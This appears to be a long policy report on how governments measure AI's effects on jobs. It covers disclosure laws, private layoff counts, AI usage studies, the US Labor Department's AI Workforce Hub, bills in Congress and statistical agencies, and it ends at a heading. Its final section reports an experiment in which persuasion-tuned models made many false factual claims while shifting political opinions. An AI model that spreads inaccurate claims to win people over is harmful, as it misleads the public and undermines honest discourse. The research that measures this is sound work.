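The law applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The employer must write "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. It must also give the type of system, the job functions to be automated, and the number, occupations and locations of the layoffs substantially due to the technology. The state's Employment Development Department will publish a summary of these notices and a statewide total every quarter.

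This would be more useful to a researcher than New York's checkbox. If an insurer reported that a language model would take over first drafts of claims letters from 60 clerks in Sacramento, an economist could check whether other insurers were cutting the same job. The state could also offer those clerks suitable training. But the law adds no new penalty for leaving out the information on AI. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the existing penalties, which include up to $500 a day for failing to give notice, are unchanged.

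Earlier drafts went further. One version required 90 days' notice for layoffs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). Workers at larger employers would also have had first claim on other jobs there. For most of its passage, the bill required employers to notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation. Unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026).

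Dropping the notice about hiring was a significant loss, because the evidence of an effect is strongest for hiring. The department must instead report to the legislature on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The law lists four things the report could include but requires only "one or more" of them, so the department could comply by summarising existing research.

The abandoned notice would have had gaps too. The final law defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as the permanent end of hiring for an occupation or position, and the report may recommend a future notice based on this definition. A firm that cut its graduate intake from 100 to 10 would still be hiring graduates, so the definition wouldn't cover the reduction.

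Connecticut is the third state with such a rule. Giella reports that Public Act 26-15, in force since October 2026, links WARN notices to whether AI or other technological change contributed to staff cuts. It also requires companies that use AI in hiring decisions to tell job applicants.

### Annual and quarterly reports

Both houses of New York's legislature approved a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The act would require publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees to report to the state every year on how they use AI and how it affects their workers.

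According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), employers' reports would include the number of employees that AI displaced, the hours it reduced, the jobs and hours it added, and the positions they chose not to refill because of it. The labour department would publish totals by sector, region and size of business.

The act would therefore cover small layoffs and unfilled vacancies, which WARN notices miss, and it would count job gains as well as losses. At last report, it had not become law. *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026), published on 4 September, described lawmakers still urging the governor to act. New York's governors often decide on bills as late as December.

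Like the Census Bureau's question about staffing, though, it would make employers estimate for themselves what their staffing would have been without AI. For example, a publisher might lose ten copy-editors in a year and replace six. Sales fell, the firm moved some titles abroad, and the remaining editors now use a language model. The publisher could honestly report that AI accounted for none of the four unfilled positions, or for all of them. The total from a thousand such reports would be precise, but it would depend largely on how each firm interpreted the question.

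The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act has the same problem. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and three members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. According to The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder*, the act would require employers to report layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining that were "substantially due" to AI. Giella says that federal agencies would have to report too. The Labor Department would publish quarterly reports and the underlying data, so researchers could look for patterns its staff had missed. Neither version had become law by 3 December 2026, and both face the same January deadline as the bills on federal surveys.

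### The private count

Most news reports on AI layoffs use figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It compiles job cuts from public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive, and records the reason each employer gives. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. That was 21 per cent of all announced cuts, and 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Blumenfeld (2026) records in *Challenger Report* that total announced cuts fell by 41 per cent over the same period, to 692,510. AI's share rose partly because other cuts fell from a 2025 level that included very large reductions in the federal workforce. If AI cuts had stayed at their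 2025 level of 54,694, their share would still have risen from 4.7 to about 9 per cent.

The official Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey has recorded roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month in recent years, or nearly 19 million in eleven months. The cuts that employers attributed to AI are less than 1 per cent of that total, and all the cuts in Challenger's count are less than 4 per cent. Most layoffs never make the news, such as when a restaurant lets two waiters go or a builder finishes a job.

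The 21 per cent figure covers only cuts that employers announced. The 1 per cent figure divides announced AI cuts by all layoffs, which assumes that AI caused none of the unannounced ones. Neither is therefore AI's true share of layoffs. If AI caused 2 per cent of the roughly 18 million layoffs outside Challenger's count, that would add about 360,000, or two and a half times the number of AI-attributed cuts in the count.

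The two sources also measure different events. Challenger counts planned cuts, which firms may cancel or spread over several years, while the official survey counts people who have already lost their jobs. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, with AI among the reasons. The official survey may take years to record any resulting layoffs. A firm that reaches its target through voluntary departures would add to Challenger's figures but not to official layoffs.

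A few large announcements can sharply change the monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November. This roughly 17-fold increase can't reflect an equal improvement in the technology's ability to replace workers. Annual totals are a better guide than monthly ones, but they also depend on how companies describe their decisions.

### Why employers name AI, or don't

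In the first half of 2025, employers attributed only 75 job cuts explicitly to AI and about 20,000 to technology more broadly, HR Dive reported. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas suspected that companies had called some AI cuts a "technological update". The firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 cuts attributed to AI for the full year, nearly all of them in the second half. AI use grew during 2025, but not nearly fast enough to explain such a jump, so companies must also have become more willing to name AI as a reason.

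Employers sometimes have good reason to exaggerate AI's role. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 would rather tell investors that the company is modernising than admit a mistake. The Assembly committee's analysis cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by the employment website Resume.org, in which 59 per cent said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The survey is not an official one, so it may not represent employers in general, but it is direct evidence that some exaggerate.

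Other firms cut jobs to pay for AI before AI can do the workers' jobs. In the spring of 2026, CBS News reported that some technology companies were moving money from labour to AI. If a company dismisses 500 people to help pay for a data centre, AI is a reason for the layoffs even if no model does any of their work. Challenger's count can include such cuts because it is based on employers' stated reasons. California's law probably wouldn't cover them, because it applies only where the technology replaces or automates jobs.

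Employers also have reasons to withhold some of what they know about AI's role in layoffs. Citing AI in a layoff notice may anger the remaining staff and their union, or discourage staff from helping to introduce the next tool. It may draw attention from politicians who want to tax or restrict AI. A dismissed worker's lawyer could also use the notice to ask how the company chose whom to replace.

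These pressures depend on the audience, since investors may reward a company for naming AI but a state labour department offers it nothing for ticking the box. The gap between Challenger's count and New York's zero is roughly what one would expect if firms adjusted their explanations for each audience, although differences in definition and coverage must account for some of it. State officials could test this by comparing each notice with what the company told investors about the same layoffs.

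Private counts therefore aren't reliable evidence of how many people AI has replaced. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that mass replacement was not visible in the labour data (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). Researchers can still use the counts to choose which industries to study. In November 2026 insurers announced 5,711 cuts, the industry's highest monthly total on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. An economist could compare employment at insurers that adopted AI early with employment at those that didn't.

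### What AI companies' records contain

AI companies can measure how much people use their models from their users' conversations, without asking managers. But these conversations contain medical details, business plans and other information that users expect to remain private.

Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025 with an analysis of about four million conversations with Claude. It used a tool called Clio, in which a model summarises each conversation so that staff don't have to read it. The summaries leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model labels each group. Clio discards groups with too few users and checks the remaining labels for private information. Researchers see the groups and their sizes.

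The model matches conversations to the nearly 20,000 tasks in the Labor Department's occupational database, which researchers also use for exposure scores. If a nurse pastes in a discharge letter and asks for a simpler version, the model might match this to the task of explaining treatment to patients. That adds one to the task's count, and the patient's name doesn't appear in the results.

In the first report, 37 per cent of conversations matched tasks from computing and mathematical occupations, which employ only about 3 per cent of American workers. Anthropic classed 43 per cent of conversations as automation, in which users mostly handed over the task, and 57 per cent as augmentation, in which they worked on the task with Claude, learned from it or had it check their work. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude delegate more, and Anthropic's September 2025 report classed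 77 per cent of that use as automation.

In the same month, OpenAI published its largest study of ChatGPT, co-written by the Harvard economist David Deming. The team sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Software removed personal information, and a model then classified the messages by topic and purpose. By June 2025, 73 per cent of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. This finding can help a government decide which ministries should study the effects, because a survey of employers would miss the non-work messages.

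The study also partly solved the problem of linking ChatGPT use to occupation. Researchers matched about 130,000 users to employment records inside a secure system, or "clean room", which released only totals for groups of at least 100 people. They could then compare how people in different occupations used ChatGPT without seeing any individual's job and messages together. A statistical agency could use the same method to link AI use to pay or unemployment, with a public body controlling the clean room.

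### What usage records miss

An AI company has data only on its own customers. If 60 people in an office use ChatGPT and 30 use Claude, including 20 who use both, adding the companies' figures gives 90 users when there are only 70. Neither company can correct the total alone. Changes over time are also ambiguous, since a fall in programming on Claude might mean programmers have switched to a rival.

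Percentages can mislead even when a company reports them accurately. If programming accounts for 400 of 1,000 conversations in one year and 600 of 2,000 in the next, its share falls from 40 to 30 per cent, although the number of programming conversations has risen by half. Governments would need absolute numbers to know whether use had risen or fallen, and companies may regard these as commercial secrets.

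Politicians have begun to treat one company's records as a measure of AI use in general. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 951 cited Anthropic's index as evidence that California ranked fifth in AI usage, behind Washington DC, Massachusetts, Washington State and New York. The index measures the use of Claude, and California's rank could be different if it included ChatGPT, Gemini and the assistants that employers buy from Microsoft.

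Classifying tasks also introduces errors. A student who asks for help with a Python exercise may look like a professional programmer. If someone asks for a finished report and then spends three hours correcting it in a word processor, the task looks automated because the company can't see the corrections. OpenAI's study excluded business accounts, where the changes that matter most to employment probably take place.

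Usage records also don't show what happens to workers, so the Stanford team had to combine Anthropic's data with payroll records. Usage data also leaves out people who don't use AI, even though AI may affect them. For example, an illustrator who has never used an image generator might lose commissions because clients use one instead.

### Agreements to share data

In May 2026 the U.S. Labor Department was seeking voluntary data-sharing agreements with technology companies and Fortune 500 firms. According to The Conference Board, the data would help the Bureau of Labor Statistics see how workplaces use AI and whether it displaces workers or changes their jobs. The department hadn't yet announced what data companies would supply or how much of it outside researchers could see.

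Under the Workforce Transparency Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that OpenAI supports, the Labor Department would collect and publish information that public and private employers chose to provide about their use of AI. An AI company would have reason to prefer this bill to the Clarity Act, because the company could demonstrate goodwill and influence the questions, and neither it nor its customers would have to disclose anything damaging. But a voluntary scheme could start sooner, since employers would have less reason to oppose it.

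AI companies made a similar promise at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, leading developers, including several Indian ones, agreed to use anonymised and aggregated data to advance understanding of how people use AI and so inform policy on jobs, skills and economic change. These commitments are also voluntary, and a company could claim to have kept them by publishing a few favourable percentages.

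The promise would be more useful if companies reported in the same way. Anthropic counts conversations, while OpenAI classified messages in its study, so a long exchange about one spreadsheet might count once in Anthropic's data and 20 times in OpenAI's. The companies could agree on a unit, a list of tasks and a reporting date without revealing anything about their users.

### Voluntary or compulsory

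Compulsory disclosure has better coverage because firms with embarrassing results can't opt out. Even The Conference Board, whose members are businesses, acknowledges that voluntary schemes risk this selection bias. But a compulsory scheme covers only what falls within its thresholds. The federal WARN Act does not cover layoffs at a firm with 90 employees, some of which a good voluntary survey might include.

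It is less clear that compelling employers to disclose information makes them more candid. New York could require employers to answer a question about AI, but none admitted that it was a substantial cause of a layoff. Inspectors cannot easily prove that it was, so a false answer carries little risk. A company that volunteers its data may be more open about details, particularly if it expects the findings to help it manage its own staff.

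Governments could make compulsory disclosures more useful by asking employers for facts instead of causes. An employer filing a notice could state whether it uses AI for any of the dismissed workers' tasks, when it started doing so and how many people it hired for the same occupation in each of the past three years. Auditors could check these answers against software contracts and payrolls. Economists could then estimate AI's effect by comparing many firms. Employers might object to the extra work, but answering these questions would require less legal judgement than deciding what "substantially due" means.

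Cost is one reason to add questions to existing forms. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) recorded an estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run, which is little for a state with some 18 million workers. The cost to employers is harder to estimate. The Conference Board notes that sharing data would require legal, personnel, technology and privacy staff to work together. New York's AI Labor Information Act would apply to banks, which already have such departments, and also to a firm with 55 employees, which may have one person who does the payroll.

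WARN notices are public and name the employer, which is appropriate for warning workers but discourages employers from answering frankly about AI. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose data that a statistical agency collected under a promise of confidentiality, and it bars the government from using the data against the firm that supplied it. Companies that sign agreements with the Labor Department would therefore want the data to go to its statistics bureau under these rules.

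The case for requiring disclosure is stronger for AI companies than for employers. A handful of developers account for most use of language models, so a government could cover much of the market with fewer than a dozen reports. Each company could report its number of users and the amount of use by task, region and type of account, leaving out small groups and without sharing any conversations. Rivals could learn trade secrets from absolute numbers, but an agency could reduce that risk by combining the companies' figures before publishing them. The agency would still need surveys or a data clean room to avoid counting the same person twice, and employment records to find out what happened to users.

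## The government offices given the task

Governments first gave the job of combining and interpreting surveys, payroll records and company data to temporary inquiries and existing auditors. The United States, Britain and China have since made it a continuing task, although the American office created for it had produced little by December 2026.

### One-off assessments

Australia was among the first countries to ask for an evaluation. In February 2023 Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, asked what opportunities and risks the new models would bring over the next two, five and ten years, and how other advanced economies were responding. The office of the chief scientist, Cathy Foley, organised the work. Four academics, Bell, Burgess, Thomas and Sadiq (2023), finished *Rapid Response Information Report: Generative AI* by 24 March, relying on existing research and other experts' advice.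 They warned that a few large, mostly American companies controlled the technology, and that Australia's own capacity in language models was relatively weak.

The Australian government released the report that June with a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI, and asked the public how it should regulate the technology. The report therefore led to a debate about rules rather than a programme for measuring effects. It could hardly have included such measurements, because it was written less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

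In Britain, the House of Lords communications committee spent several months examining how the country should respond to language models over the following three years. It questioned 41 witnesses and read over 900 pages of written evidence. It mainly concluded that the government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety and risked missing the opportunities (UK Parliament, 2024). The committee wanted more computing power and digital skills, fairer treatment of copyright holders, open competition, and faster action on near-term risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It also noted that no early warning indicators existed for catastrophic risks and asked for some as a priority.

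The committee's full report found no plausible evidence that AI was about to cause widespread unemployment, though employment was not among the committee's five headline subjects. In its reply that spring, the government defended its approach and declined to take a clear position on copyright. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, publicly criticised this. Neither the committee nor the government proposed a regular count of jobs gained or lost.

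The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which took on some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), published *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* in April 2025. Its staff reviewed research and interviewed officials, companies and academics. They concluded that generative AI might displace workers and spread false information, but that definitive statements were difficult because the technology was changing quickly and developers disclosed little about it. Evidence on energy and water use was also limited because companies generally did not report how much their models used.

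GAO offered policymakers options, including improving data collection and leaving current policy unchanged. An agency that receives a formal GAO recommendation has 180 days to tell Congress what it will do, but no department had to respond to these options.

These inquiries can't show a trend because each addressed a different question at a different time. A permanent office could study the same question every year and correct its earlier answers.

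### The AI Workforce Research Hub

Under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Labor Department was to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub with help from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP. The hub was to produce recurring analyses, practical advice on education and workforce policy, and scenarios for "a range of potential AI impact levels", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026).

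Scenarios are useful even when nobody knows which one will happen. The United States has about 18 million office and administrative workers. If AI displaced 1 per cent of them in a year, 180,000 people would need new work, and at 10 per cent, 1.8 million would. A state could calculate in advance whether its unemployment offices could process its share of the claims.

The Hub launched later than planned. Keith Sonderling, then deputy labor secretary, said in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* that the department would open it in January 2026. He thought the greatest challenge would probably be the speed of change, not job losses, and wanted the Hub to turn research into changes in training programmes.

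By March, Sonderling was describing the Hub more as a central source for material such as the department's AI literacy framework and information on the legal consequences of using AI in hiring, according to GovCIO Media's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*. This material might help a college or a personnel manager, but it doesn't measure the effects of AI.

In late April Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, returned to the Hub's original purpose when he told FedScoop that it would open in "the coming months" and become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work". He said many of the companies supplying data had never shared it in this way.

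The Labor Department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies by August. Sonderling, by then acting secretary, named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies sharing data, and promised to make the findings public. "The government does not have the data," he said in Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The companies were to help the department understand how businesses use AI and to share their own expectations for its adoption. Records of use would be more valuable than these expectations, because the companies are predicting the growth of their own products.

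The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share "data and insights". It describes the Hub as a research and development lab that "will be" set up, and presents no findings, data sets or publication dates. The text probably dates from the middle of 2026, since it calls Keith Sonderling acting secretary. He took over when Lori Chavez-DeRemer left in April, and the Senate confirmed him as secretary on 30 September (CBS News, *Senate confirms Keith Sonderling as labor secretary*, 2026).

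SCSP and NVIDIA, both founding partners of the Hub, organised a task force that reported on 2 December 2026. According to EconoTimes, they recommended a Labor Department partnership to combine public and private data. This is close to what the Hub was supposed to do, so the organisers apparently thought that most of the work was still ahead.

### GovAI's design and the result

In December 2025, before the Hub's planned opening, GovAI published a four-part design for it. The table compares that design with what existed a year later.

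| GovAI's proposal | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anonymised usage data from AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Google | OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google are partners. Anthropic and xAI are not on the list. |
| Data on jobs, pay and hiring from firms such as ADP, LinkedIn, Revelio Labs and Indeed | LinkedIn and Indeed are partners. ADP and Revelio Labs are not on the list, but the payroll and personnel software firms UKG, Workday and Deel are. |
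| An AI supplement to the monthly household survey, questions about AI spending in the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey, and continued AI questions in the BTOS | The BTOS still asks about AI. The household survey does not. |
| A voluntary committee of leading economists to analyse the data and publish regular forecasts | The Hub's page mentions no such committee. |

ADP and Anthropic, whose records the Stanford team combined to study young workers, are among those missing from the list. Other companies could supply similar data, and Walmart and PepsiCo, which are on the list, could show how large employers outside the technology industry use AI. The list includes no trade union, although Stockton had said that unions needed to be involved. Union members could report changes that an employer's records do not show, such as a faster pace of work or closer monitoring.

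Under GovAI's design, researchers could link AI use to employment, earnings and hiring in each occupation. If OpenAI's records showed that paralegals use ChatGPT twice as much as a year ago, and Workday's showed that law firms hired 10 per cent fewer paralegals, the Hub could check whether hiring also fell in other occupations where use doubled. This would improve on exposure scores, but it would not show whether the firms that cut hiring were the ones using ChatGPT. To find out, the Hub would need to match records by employer, and a promise to share "insights" may not cover that.

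Voluntary data-sharing may still make later studies easier. The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* advised companies to treat the initiative as an early sign of future disclosure requirements, and to record which tasks AI supports or replaces and which groups of employees it affects. Companies that follow this advice will have the baseline records that were missing from the first wave of adoption.

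### The AI Workforce PREPARE Act

A future labor secretary could close the Hub, because it is based on an action plan, not a law. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, S. 3339, would require the Labor Department to have such a hub. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill in December 2025 with the support of John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. Another Democrat and two more Republicans are co-sponsors.

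Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes the main provisions. The Labor Department could hire AI experts and would have to track how workers move between jobs that AI affects. It would develop benchmarks of which tasks AI may automate, to help officials see where workers might need retraining. Federal surveys would include questions about AI at work. Companies could volunteer data on their adoption of AI, but employers would have to report whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

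Tracking moves between jobs would fill a gap, because the number of workers in an occupation doesn't show where those who leave it go. If 1,000 bookkeepers leave the occupation in a year, 600 might become better-paid accountants, or 600 might become delivery drivers. The number of bookkeepers falls by the same amount in both cases, but only those who become delivery drivers are likely to need help.

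The benchmarks would be harder to build. They would be another kind of exposure score, with the same weaknesses as the existing ones, and the department would have to update them whenever models improved. A list from early 2025 would describe much weaker models than those on sale in December 2026. The power to hire experts is therefore important for building the benchmarks and keeping them current.

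At a Senate hearing on 29 July 2026, witnesses mostly supported the bill's aim but wanted it to do more. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions, so that surveys would measure the same thing. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, wanted officials to link firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and pay, and to measure new one-person businesses promptly. Otherwise, a designer who loses a salaried job and starts freelancing with AI tools might be counted only as a job loss. She also said that measurement should work under several possible futures, since a system designed to detect slow changes in tasks could miss a sudden wave of layoffs.

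Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes hiring by skill instead of degree, worried about mid-level jobs. A firm that automates the demanding parts of junior work may save money now but have nobody ready to become a supervisor later. An office that reports only on current employment would miss this, so the Hub would also need to track promotions.

The hearing is the bill's last known step, and the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not pass it. Even if it passes, the Hub could still close, as OTA did when Congress stopped funding it despite the law that established it.

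### Six bills in Congress

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from June 2026, examines six bills from the year ending 15 March 2026. They are the PREPARE Act; the Clarity Act, which would make employers report AI-related job changes; the Workforce of the Future Act; the AI Workforce Training Act; the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act; and the Economy of the Future Commission Act. Both parties are interested in the subject, but not every bill has sponsors from both. For example, FedScoop reported that three Senate Democrats introduced the Workforce of the Future Act.

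GovAI divides the bills' aims into measuring AI's effects and training workers for them. The Clarity Act would rely on reports that employers must file, whereas the PREPARE Act would combine surveys, voluntary data and forecasts, and require disclosure only for mass layoffs. The PREPARE Act would therefore let analysts compare sources. If employers attributed few layoffs to AI while hiring fell sharply at firms that had adopted it, the Hub would notice the conflict.

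The training proposals use pilots, grants and tax credits for employers. Some include evaluations of the programmes, which would help Congress avoid paying for courses that don't lead to jobs.

GovAI questions whether officials can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers it is likely to displace. Misidentifying those workers could be expensive. Suppose a model identifies 100,000 workers as at risk, but only 30,000 of them would lose their jobs. At $5,000 per course, training all 100,000 would cost $500 million, or nearly $17,000 for each worker who needed it. The other 70,000 might still benefit, but a government with a fixed budget would have less to spend on workers the model missed.

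The second doubt is whether training grants could keep up if AI displaced workers quickly. The Workforce of the Future Act would provide tens of millions of dollars in grants. At $5,000 a person, $50 million would train 10,000 people, while 1 per cent of the American labour force is about 1.7 million. The grants could test which courses work, but Congress would need to have a much larger programme ready for rapid displacement.

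GovAI therefore wants further legislation to strengthen unemployment insurance, prepare for drastic changes in the labour market and design policies that expand or shrink with AI's effects. Such policies, like the task force's thresholds, need timely figures that both parties accept.

### Britain and China

Britain announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026. It monitors AI's effects on the economy and the labour market and advises ministers on when policy needs to change, with help from a panel of outside experts. Its task is narrower than that of the Hub, which is also meant to be a portal for training material. Being close to ministers should help the unit's findings inform their decisions, though it also gives ministers more influence over what the unit studies.

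The British government already has a source that the Hub lacks, the pay reports that employers send to the tax authority whenever they pay their staff. Statisticians use these records to publish monthly figures on nearly all employees by age and industry. The records don't include occupations, so statisticians can tell whether fewer young people work in finance, but not whether banks stopped hiring analysts or cashiers.

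China has given its officials a more interventionist mandate. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council told them to assess the employment risks of AI applications, steer innovation towards uses that create jobs, and reduce the harm to employment. In January 2026 the labour ministry said it was preparing a policy on AI's effects on jobs. The ministry also maintains the official list of occupations, and in 2024 it added one for people who apply generative AI systems, which the American occupational codes still lack.

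An assessment that can lead officials to discourage a product is more powerful than a report from the Hub, but it also gives companies and local governments a stronger motive to understate job losses. Outsiders would need reliable public statistics to check the results. China's statistics bureau suspended its youth unemployment figures in August 2023, after the rate for June reached 21.3 per cent. It resumed publication in January 2024 with a rate of 14.9 per cent, which is not comparable with the earlier figure because it excluded students.

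### Money and response rates

All the American proposals depend on statistical agencies that are struggling with their existing work. In 2013 about 90 per cent of eligible households answered the monthly Current Population Survey, but by 2025 fewer than 70 per cent did. If the response rate falls from 90 to 68 per cent and the sample stays the same size, the survey loses about a quarter of its replies and its margin of error grows by about 15 per cent. Enlarging the sample by 20 per cent, as the government did in 2001, would not be enough to replace the lost replies.

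An AI unit can't produce convincing findings about small groups of workers if the country's main labour survey can't reliably count the unemployed. Britain had this problem in 2023, when the response rate for its Labour Force Survey fell to about 17 per cent. That October, the Office for National Statistics suspended its usual estimates of employment and unemployment.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also been short of staff. In 2025 it stopped collecting consumer prices in Buffalo, New York; Lincoln, Nebraska; and Provo, Utah, because it lacked the resources. The administration's 2026 budget proposed cutting the bureau's funding by about 8 per cent. Company data could fill some gaps, and Axios reports that the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, has set up a task force to look for faster sources. But a company's customers may not represent the whole population, so the availability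 of private data is a poor reason to cut the public surveys.

### The dismissal of the statistics chief

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He accused her of rigging the figures to make him look bad. Axios notes that he had no evidence for this.

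Revisions can be large without any manipulation. The bureau bases its first monthly estimate on the replies that have arrived, and recalculates it as others come in. Suppose the employers that reply on time have 60 per cent of all jobs, and their employment has grown by 0.1 per cent. The late employers have the other 40 per cent, and their employment has fallen by 0.1 per cent. In an economy with 160 million jobs, the first estimate would be a gain of 160,000 jobs and the final one a gain of 32,000.

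Critics of the dismissal pointed out that the commissioner does not collect or calculate the figures. William Beach, whom Trump appointed to the post in his first term, called the firing groundless. Economists across the political spectrum warned that political interference could undermine confidence in the data.

A year later, Sonderling told Axios that many people no longer trusted the bureau. He blamed a large downward revision, released after the 2024 election, which showed that job growth under President Biden had been weaker than first reported. He promised to be more open about how the bureau makes revisions.

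This is a better argument than the accusation of rigging, because an error of hundreds of thousands of jobs matters to anyone who relied on the first figure, but it does not show political bias. Once a year, the bureau checks its survey against the fuller unemployment insurance records. In August 2024, eleven weeks before the election, it announced that this check would probably remove 818,000 jobs from its estimate for March of that year. An agency trying to help the Democrats would have had a strong reason to wait. The estimates would improve with better response rates and more staff, which replacing the commissioner does not provide.

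The bureau had no Senate-confirmed head for about a year. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, one of the bureau's own economists. He had told senators that the public needed to know the bureau's decisions were "driven by science rather than politics". Choosing a career economist should reassure users of the data, but the underlying problem remains because the president can end the commissioner's four-year term early.

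The Hub has less protection than the bureau. A 2018 law requires departments to let their statistical agencies produce objective figures, but a research lab inside the Labor Department would not automatically count as a statistical agency. The department also has a stake in the findings, because its leaders want companies to adopt AI faster and Sonderling has already predicted that AI will assist workers more than replace them. He may be right, but a Hub report supporting his prediction would persuade few sceptics if his staff had chosen which company data to publish.

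Letting the Bureau of Labor Statistics run the data partnership, as the task force proposes, would deal with part of this problem, since the bureau announces release dates in advance and publishes its methods. GovAI's expert committee would also help, because it would report to congressional committees and the public as well as to the department, so officials would find it harder to delay an unwelcome forecast.

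## Tests of persuasion, dependence and public information

Statistical agencies count jobs and measure pay, but they publish no monthly figures on how chatbots affect people's opinions or loneliness. Researchers who study these effects have to collect their own data by asking people about their opinions, moods or knowledge. They can often randomly assign participants to different models, which gives them an advantage over labour economists. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that also tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has run some of the largest such experiments.

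### A persuasion experiment from start to finish

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that AISI staff and university researchers ran between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments tested 19 language models on more than 76,000 British adults and 707 political issues.

The team recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in research, and excluded anyone who failed a short writing test. Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to talk with a model instructed to argue for that opinion or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Those talking with the model could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards,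 everyone rated the statements again. In one of the experiments, the team asked participants to rate them a third time a month later.

Researchers use the control group to estimate what people would have thought without talking to the model. If average agreement afterwards is 60 among people who talked to the model and 50 in the control group, the effect is 10 points. This is an average change, not the share of people who changed sides, so it could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that one person in five moved by 50.

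Researchers need few people to detect persuasion but thousands to compare how persuasive two models are. A common rule of thumb puts the number needed in each group at 16 × (s ÷ d)², where s is the standard deviation of people's answers and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If s is 20 points, detecting a 10-point effect requires 64 people per group, and detecting a 1-point difference between models requires 6,400.

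The model would also look more persuasive than it was if people it annoyed dropped out before the second rating. Between 2 and 4 per cent of participants left after the assignment. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that these people had not changed their minds, and the main results held.

### Facts, true and false

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. In a separate comparison, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

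Giving the models personal information about each user added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people worry about this kind of persuasion. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Training aimed at persuasion could add more. The researchers built a second model that chose which of at least 12 draft replies to send by predicting which would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A government that monitored only the largest developers would therefore miss some persuasive models.

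The researchers also compared eight styles of argument, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive.

Many of the models' factual claims were wrong. Across all the experiments, 81 per cent of their checkable claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so someone talking to it would have read nine or ten inaccurate claims rather than about two.

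The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. So in principle, a developer could make a persuasive model more truthful without making it less persuasive. But the combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, at 15.9 points, produced inaccurate claims 30 per cent of the time, nearly twice the average.

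### Models against debaters and canvassers

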